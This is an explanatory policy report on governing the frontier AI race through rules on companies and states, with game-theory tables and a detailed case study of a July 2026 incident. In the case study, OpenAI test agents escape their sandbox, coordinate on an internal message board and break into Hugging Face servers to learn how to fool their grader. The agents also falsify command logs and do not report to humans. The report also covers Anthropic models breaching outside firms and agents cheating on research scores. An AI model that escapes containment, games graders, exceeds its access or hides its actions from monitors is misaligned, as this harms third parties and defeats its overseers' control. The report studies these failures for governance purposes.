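# Governing the AI race through companies and states rather than through constraints on models

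## The race, and the three levels at which it can be governed

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. They compete with Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies. These companies are called frontier developers, or labs, and their most advanced systems are called frontier models. Governments also have a stake in the competition. OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, describes the strongest systems as increasingly vital to countries' security and competitiveness. AI governance covers the laws, agreements and institutions that steer these systems and the competition to build them. People in the field have long disagreed about which of the two to act on first.

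### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights batch by batch to improve the predictions.

This takes compute, meaning arithmetic operations on specialised chips in large data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence for policymakers, reports announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations in 2025. Much AI policy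 is about chips because they are physical objects that a government can count and stop at a border.

Pretraining alone yields a model that continues text well but is unreliable at most other things. Developers then refine the model in post-training, much of which is now reinforcement learning. The developer sets the model tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the first results to convince the company it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a chain of thought before they answer, came in mid-2023. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that improvements now come increasingly from post-training. Developers also use these methods to build agents, which are models that carry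 out many steps with software tools and little supervision.

The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. If the developer publishes the file, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can also retrain it, including to change its safeguards.

Developers don't write a model's behaviour by hand and can't simply read it off the weights, so they use alignment techniques, which InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) defines as techniques that aim to make systems behave in line with human intentions. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the grader scores highly, which may differ slightly from what the developer wanted. Developers therefore add model-level constraints by training the model to refuse certain requests, testing it before release and monitoring it in use. OpenAI itself says that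 monitoring gets harder as models improve.

Developers also use AI to build AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that they routinely use it to write training code, design hardware and generate training data. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it is "full" when no human takes part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the loop had made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He has inside knowledge, but he also has a company to promote. If he is right, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it used to, because the leader can use its better model to help build the next one.

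### Two developers, two games

A race dynamic is competition in which each developer or state moves faster, or takes more risk, than they would all choose together. Not all competition is like this. OpenAI credits commercial rivalry with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that rivalry can also raise safety standards. Recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, but admits that it works best for the company in the lead and that leading speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy draws others into the race for speed as well as the race to the top, which is not worth it if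 the "top" is still well short of safe.

So we need to isolate the harmful part, which simple game theory can do. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. Each cell below gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic argument. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
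| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. A gets one point more by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. Promises don't help, because a developer that believes its rival's promise still does better by breaking its own. An authority can make restraint the better choice by imposing a penalty of more than 1 point on anyone who races. With a penalty of 2, for example, racing yields 2 against a restrained rival and 0 against a racing one, while restraint still yields 3 and 1.

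In the second game, restraining together is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3, the reverse of the first game. This may be because the winner of a reckless race also has to live with what it has built. Game theorists call this kind of game an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by copying B. If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable outcomes (Nash equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone), whereas in the prisoner's dilemma only mutual racing is stable.

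If A puts the probability that B will restrain at *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half. If the developer that restrains alone got 0 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to two thirds, so the more a company fears being left behind, the more assurance it needs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation puts racing exactly one point ahead at every value of *p*, so no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice.

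The formal literature is divided over which game real developers are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is dangerous enough to be a trust dilemma. As the tables show, the answer depends on whether a developer would rather win a reckless race or share a careful one. OpenAI claims to prefer the careful race, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future. In the same statement, it complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs hold to comparable standards. Taken at face value, this describes a player in an assurance game who lacks the assurance. But a player in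 a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to publish the same words, so such statements are weak evidence of which game a developer is playing.

A also has to believe that B sees the danger, because if B's payoffs are those of the first table, B will race whatever it has promised. When the heads of the American labs endorsed a slower pace in September, Berkowitz (2026) raised this problem about China in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, writing that nobody there was having the same kind of moment. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, which is useful for anyone designing rules without knowing which game B is playing. A penalty of 2 on racing makes restraint the better choice in both tables, whereas reassurance works only in the second.

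### Where a rule can bind

The competitors in an AI race can be companies or countries. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that role-play exercises produced races strictly between companies, between companies backed by states, and directly between states. A rule can therefore apply to states, to companies or, at the lowest level, to the model itself. Rules at the upper two levels count as race-level, or "upstream", governance when they change how the parties compete, especially how fast they move.

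It is easy to assign a governance measure to the wrong level, because what it assesses is often not what it binds. We can identify the right level by asking what the measure assesses, whom it binds, and which choice it changes.

| Measure | What it looks at | Whom it binds | Which choice it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons | The model's answers | Nobody outside the developer | What the model does for a user |
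| A capability threshold | The model's test results | The developer | Whether and when to go on to a stronger model |
| An export control on AI chips | Chips sold abroad | The companies that sell them | How much compute developers in the rival state can use |
| A treaty on the pace of AI development | Chips, data centres or training runs | The states that sign | How fast each state lets its developers go |

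The capability threshold in the second row is a measured level of ability at which further duties or limits begin to apply. OpenAI's November proposal, for example, would set thresholds mainly by perplexity, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains as a measure of how well a language model predicts text. (A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations; lower is better.) The developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going further, which affects its timetable but places no requirement on the model. This is therefore a rule on companies, but it depends on measuring a model, so any weakness in the measurement weakens the rule. InfoCom reports that Pachocki concedes perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from step-by-step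 reasoning, which now come from post-training.

The first row is also complicated. A developer can use refusal training without anyone else's agreement, which is its main appeal. For the same reason, the developer can weaken it at any time, and it has no effect on a competitor's model. If a law requires the safeguard, someone outside the company can enforce it, but the law is then a constraint on the company rather than on the model.

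The chip control is odd in a different way, because it restricts sellers in one country to limit what developers in another can do.

### The claim, and what stands against it

This report examines the claim that governance should act first on the competition, by binding companies and states, and only then on the models. The rationale is that if dangerous capabilities arrive later, safety research, security and law have longer to catch up. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. This approach is usually called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more tightly as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction.

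The main objection to relying on constraints in the model is that the company deciding how thorough to make them is itself in a hurry. One country's rules on companies don't bind companies in another, so an American slowdown that lasted longer than the American lead would give China the lead, as Amodei accepts. An agreement between the two states could cover companies in both, but neither government can easily tell whether the other is complying, and no higher authority exists to penalize cheating, as a prisoner's dilemma requires.

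In early December 2026, no federal law limits how fast the leading American AI developers may go, though they are asking for limits. Anthropic and OpenAI both published new appeals on 30 November, which VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported as a plea for strict limits. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. State laws in California and New York, which Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes as transparency legislation, deal with disclosure and let the companies set their own pace. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that one of its two sponsors was rewriting it and had not yet released the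 full text. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at no less than 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Many Democrats want to legislate, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain and reported that the president bristles at anything that might hinder the industry.

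## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: what constraints on models can and cannot do

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had instructed them to. OpenAI published a long technical account and let outside researchers read the agents' records, so we know far more about this failure than about most others. This makes it a good test of the view that rules on models are the more reliable kind of governance.

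### Four kinds of constraint

Developers constrain their models in four main ways. The first, alignment training, aims to stop a model from attempting harmful things at all by shaping its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when nobody is checking. For example, a grader can score how the model did a task as well as whether it finished, so that failing honestly earns more than succeeding by cheating. A familiar weakness of this training is reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing program that learned to hit the same targets over and over for points and never finished the race.

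Refusals and filters mainly address misuse by users. The developer trains the model to refuse and adds classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. These measures should stop someone from getting help with a cyberattack, for example.

Testing should stop a developer from releasing a model whose abilities exceed its safeguards. To measure the full extent of those abilities, the developer has to switch off the filters that would hide some of them. It therefore runs these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from real systems.

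Monitoring is meant to catch whatever the other constraints miss. A second model reads an agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes as it works) and alerts staff in time to intervene.

These constraints depend on one another. When a test removes the filters, safety relies more on the sandbox, the monitor and the model's own dispositions.

### How the attack came about

The behaviour began in May, while OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), some of the training tasks were accidentally impossible because they depended on files that the agents had no permitted way to fetch. On 12 May, an agent left a note on a shared internal service for installing software, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and left their own. Within two weeks, agents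 were using the service to exchange messages and access the internet.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw some of the activity in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the message board, but they advised that the test run could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the response still did not clearly understand how the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI as having missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

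The restarted tests included ExploitGym, which asks an agent to attack a program through one specified flaw and return a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on the rebuilt service, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

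Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

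On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. The attack itself began the next day, and over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined it. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. Some agents then went back to OpenAI's own systems and, on 19 July, gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began investigating only after an alert that day. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier, without knowing who was behind it.

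### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of getting clues about how to fool the grader. Early reports had described the attack as a theft of test answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving their tasks. But they had also read the research paper behind ExploitGym and inferred from it that the grader would check how they had obtained each flag. They then spent most of their effort learning how to fool it.

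The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60 and solutions for about 30. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail, and the categories overlap. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, but they misunderstood how it was graded. OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how they had found the flag, so they could have submitted the flags they already had.

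Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was off limits. One described it as "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting what was going on, but none that did so.

In WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects to the talk of rogue AI. He argues that people at OpenAI chose to switch the safeguards off and that the agents followed their instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, says in the same article that the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model carrying out cyber operations. Cools is right about the safeguards, but his claim about the instructions is weaker, because they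 told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

### Which safeguards failed, and which were missing

By OpenAI's own account, much of what it normally relies on was not in place, so the incident probably doesn't show that constraints on models fail in general.

| Constraint | Its state in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trained dispositions | They failed. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and serious cases of unauthorised communication grew more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. |
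| Refusals and filters | OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. The standing instructions and automatic reviewers in its commercial products were absent too. |
| Sandbox | Agents got out through previously unknown flaws in supporting software. |
| Monitoring of reasoning | OpenAI was not running it on these tests. |
| Security alerts | They went off in June and early July, but OpenAI did not grasp what they meant. |

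So the incident tested only the dispositions, the sandbox and the security alerts. The first two failed, and the alerts achieved little because staff misread them.

OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that its normal product settings, which were absent in the incident, could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI is assessing its own safeguards, and by then it had tuned its monitoring to detect this behaviour. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and OpenAI fell short in this respect in June.

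A hundredfold reduction also matters less when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents at once. Roughly speaking, it would have cut the 700 attackers to about seven, who could not have repeated an attack that relied on hundreds sharing the work. But a single agent started the message board, and a single agent found the passwords and posted them for the rest. A safeguard that makes each agent much less likely to misbehave can still fail if one agent can share what it finds with all the others.

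### Other companies

Anthropic checked its own records after OpenAI disclosed its incident. According to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had entered the systems of outside organisations. The cause differed from that of OpenAI's incident. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that a configuration error had left the models connected to the open internet. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. This suggests a less alarming disposition than continuing an attack after recognising that it is out of bounds. The failure of monitoring is arguably as bad, though, because the earliest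 case dated from April and Anthropic didn't start looking until 23 July.

The problem extends beyond these two companies. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. None of the known cases matches the July incident in scale, and in September OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranked it as the most severe such activity from its own models. OpenAI made this particular series of mistakes, but the conditions behind it, including agents that cheat when stuck and tests run with the filters off, are common across the industry. Amodei drew the same conclusion in September, when he urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

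### Three objections to relying on these constraints

People who want governance to start with the race argue that competition leaves developers too little time for any of this work. Amodei warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom that makes the risks worse. The incident is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. It may have been acting in haste, or its staff may have misunderstood what they had found. OpenAI said in its technical report that monitoring was lacking because earlier efforts had concentrated on internal coding rather than research, but that doesn't explain why research came second. The outside investigators couldn't settle the matter either, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

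After the incident, OpenAI paused some training to make repairs. It reports that the work took substantial engineering effort and delayed its frontier research. Rivals in a race need not match that month or two of restraint, so a company has a reason to put off such work until an accident forces it, even if nobody there decides to neglect safety.

A second objection is that OpenAI can require monitoring of its own agents but not of anyone else's. It expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals and run it without a monitor. No open-weight model took part in the July attack, so the incident doesn't test this objection directly. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models responsible and locked away their weights, although it found one more version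 still in use on 29 July. The developer of an open-weight model could not have done this, because the copies would have been on other people's computers.

The third objection is that models are becoming harder to monitor. The evidence from July points both ways. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million message board entries. They could not read all this themselves, so they used about $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, read it. The model made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. The agents had also learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small experiments in doing so. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that no such attempt it observed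 affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but this is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs that the investigators found in transcripts OpenAI supplied.

However, the agents made little effort to hide their reasoning. They wrote openly about cheating, and the deception they planned was almost always aimed at an automatic grader or a security check. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive people, though they warn that their search could have missed stronger ones. Monitoring of reasoning therefore still looked useful in July 2026, and OpenAI's failure was not having turned it on. The incident supports the objection about volume, since people now need AI systems to find out what other AI systems have done. It gives much less support to the fear that models already hide their intentions from the people watching them.

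### What defenders of the constraints can reply

Defenders can point out that companies acted quickly after the incident because these constraints need nobody else's agreement. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of internet access. Within weeks, faster than any treaty could have done it, OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

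Constraints also improve with research, and researchers can learn from failures what to fix. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping. It is also building training exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. These measures address two direct causes of the July attack. It is unknown whether they will work on a future model that fails in some other way, and OpenAI cautions that the next incident may not look like this one.

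Slowing the race does not fix models' faults by itself. If developers took an extra year to reach the next level of capability but spent none of it on training and monitoring, the same faults would appear a year later. Those who favour pacing generally accept this. Amodei wants the extra time for safety work, so he too is relying on constraints on models.

The two sides therefore differ mostly over speed. If constraints improve faster than capabilities, governments can leave the race alone and insist on good safeguards. Amodei doubts that constraints will improve that fast. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as the one in July, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is a guess by someone arguing for a slower pace, and the incident can't confirm it. It is discouraging, though, that OpenAI had about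 two months between the first note in May and the attack on Hugging Face and did not fix a problem that some of its own staff had seen.

### Why aligned models would not end the race

So far we have assumed that the danger comes from models that disobey. But even if the research succeeds completely and every model does exactly what its owner wants, models will still help owners who want to get ahead of their rivals.

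Better alignment could even make racing more attractive. In the assurance game described earlier, mutual restraint was worth 4 and racing alone only 3, because winning recklessly was dangerous. Suppose safer models remove much of that danger and raise the payoff from racing alone to 5. Racing is now the better choice if the rival shows restraint (5 rather than 4), and it is still the better choice if the rival races (2 rather than 1). The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, so trust between the developers is no longer enough to prevent a race. Safer models would presumably also make mutual racing less harmful, so the developers might still end up better off than before.

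Andrew Critch (2021) gives a longer version of this argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. He imagines companies that automate their management one after another because those that don't will lose business. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, grow too fast and become too complicated for anyone to supervise, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. No single system has to seize power for this to happen. Critch argues that some processes are robust to the choices of the individuals in them, because if one drops out, another takes its place.

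*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over that work, they need people less, and people's influence may shrink as a result. Competing states would put themselves at a disadvantage by holding back. A long series of reasonable decisions to use the cheaper and faster option would be enough to bring this about, again without any rebellion by the machines.

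One reply is that a truly aligned model would warn its owner where the race was heading and might help rivals negotiate a way out. That could be decisive in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where an owner does better by racing even if it believes the warning. The reply is also weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, because the people who lose influence in their account may not own any AI systems whose advice would count.

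The Hugging Face incident has almost no bearing on this fourth objection, because the agents were acting against their owner's wishes. At most, it loosely parallels Critch's point about individuals who drop out. OpenAI records that some agents came across the message board, judged the attack unethical and declined to join, but the attack went ahead with the hundreds that remained.

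## Buying time: the pause letter of 2023 and the calls of 2026

Two open letters, published three years apart, have called for AI developers to slow down, or for ways to make them slow down, so that safety work can catch up.

### What the letters asked for

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Amodei and OpenAI's chief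 executive, Sam Altman, did not sign because it was still early days. AI ethics researchers including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the letter focused on hypothetical threats and ignored existing misuse of AI.

*Pacing the Frontier* came out in July 2026. By 29 July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Fist and Khan later put the number above 1,300 in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

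The 2023 letter specified how long a pause should last but offered little means of enforcing it, while the 2026 letter asked for the means of enforcement first and left the length open. Some people want those means in place without wanting to use them immediately. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, writes that until the Hugging Face attack he would have opposed forcing labs to slow down, because the tools were poor and it was too early, though he already favoured moving resources into safety work.

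The second letter may also have had an effect by being public. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. If developers are in an assurance game, such knowledge could help them trust one another. But the signatories were employees, and those who commented did so in a personal capacity, so no company had promised anything. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that progress might soon require a slowdown, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

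### Whether a pause made sense in 2023

In his September essay, Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because there was no good use for the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models offer an almost endless supply of insight, so "an extra year or two" would now greatly reduce the risk.

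He is right about some of the evidence. Nobody could have learned in 2023 how hundreds of agents share a discovery and act on it together, because no model could yet do what the agents did in July.

But the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter did answer Amodei's question about how to use the time. It called for labs and independent experts to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. It also called for policymakers to set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power, establish liability for harm and fund safety research. None of this requires a model that can deceive people. Much of it was still missing in 2026. Anthropic committed to permanent outside evaluators only in September of that year, as the first part of Amodei's three-step plan. His comparison with bacteria is a fair reply to a pause for alignment research, but it does not answer the case for building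 institutions. Still, more than three years were not enough to build them, so six months probably would not have been either.

The "year or two" is harder to test. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if companies use AI to speed up safety research. This doesn't quite contradict the September claim, since halving a large risk greatly reduces it but still leaves a large risk. It does conflict with Amodei's second essay, where he writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or why he expects to find out in time if it can't.

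### The argument for buying time

The two letters and Amodei's essays rely on roughly the same argument.

1. AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, so holding back capability holds back danger.
2. Work on safety, security and law takes calendar time, which extra money and staff can't fully replace.
3. Developers and governments would use the extra time for that work.
4. Nobody less careful reaches the dangerous capabilities first.

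If all four premises hold, delay lowers the risk. Whether the world should delay also depends on whether that reduction in risk outweighs the benefits lost by waiting.

### Capability, danger and stockpiled chips

The Hugging Face incident is evidence that more capable models are more dangerous, since a weaker model with the same dispositions could not have broken in. It is less clear how fast the danger is growing. Fist and Khan note that Anthropic's measurements suggest a steeper trend for its recent models, which fits Amodei's claim of a drastic acceleration. But the independent index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation, showed no recent speed-up as of August.

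One objection to the first premise is that holding back capability may only store up danger for later. A limit on training does not stop factories from making chips. Suppose a developer's stock of chips doubles every year. After a two-year pause, it could resume training with four times the computing power, and capabilities might jump, giving everyone less time to react than steady growth would. The AI Futures Project calls such unused computing power "dry tinder" and warns that it could lead to a very fast rise in capabilities once an international agreement collapsed. It adds that companies could spend a pause generating training data for later, and that their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

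This problem is serious if a long pause ends suddenly, because so much has accumulated by then. It is smaller if the limit rises gradually, and a pause of a few months would leave few chips idle.

### How much calendar time safety work needs

AI systems may be able to do some safety research much faster than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, they chose a small open-weight model and had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to train the fault out of it. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score from a separate evaluation program. The agents repeated this cycle for up to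 48 hours.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

For example, a model that went from 40% to 70% would earn 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five tests for each fault with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, so a method that fixed one problem but did nothing for another scored zero. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

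For all ten faults, the leading method improved the model on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for wider testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, each with up to eight hours, submitted ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favours the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, but none of the reported methods came from cheating.

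In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours aligning an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on that same kind of audit, so 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

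If a fault has a good test, researchers may be able to reduce it considerably in a few days, and an extra year looks like more than enough. But new and rare faults often have no test. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the behaviour behind the July incident developed during that kind of training. They expect safety research to slow when a fault appears only after days of agent work, because each experiment then takes days too. So calendar time probably matters most for poorly understood faults.

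The study also complicates Amodei's comparison with bacteria. Its main experiments used models with about 2 to 7 billion weights, tiny by frontier standards, and the researchers could still learn something from the small models' faults. But those researchers were frontier AI models from 2026, which nobody had in 2023.

Automated research could also waste the time it saves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so AI systems could produce convincing results with critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then go ahead, wrongly believing that its next model was aligned. This could happen even if no AI system tried to sabotage the work.

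A pause can come too early, because the value of extra time depends on which models are available to study. The AI Futures Project thinks that time gained late is worth more, since haste is more dangerous then and smarter AI can help with the safety work. In August its members agreed that AI development should slow down sharply once companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for this milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to slow down that much immediately. Waiting is also risky, because AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that it has reached this one. By December, Lifland was arguing for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious.

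### Whether anyone would use the time

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants the time to run the labs more carefully and to work on alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Pachocki's view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

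A company forced to slow down might use the time to develop new products or prepare its next large model instead of doing safety work. Zvi thinks the labs massively underinvest in safety, even for their own interests. If he is right, we have little reason to expect more time alone to change that.

Fist and Khan deal with this by defining pacing to include how resources are used. In their proposal, policymakers would identify the kinds of automated AI research that carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. They would then give companies incentives to move staff and chips out of that research and into safety work, the spread of useful AI and defences against misuse. This relies less on good intentions, but somebody would have to check what the companies did with their chips.

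### Who might get there first

A delay also fails if it lets a less careful developer take the lead. Lifland quotes Amodei's second essay, which calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. If a rule left out some developers, research could also move to a less careful company in the same country, which is why the 2023 letter required a pause to include all key actors.

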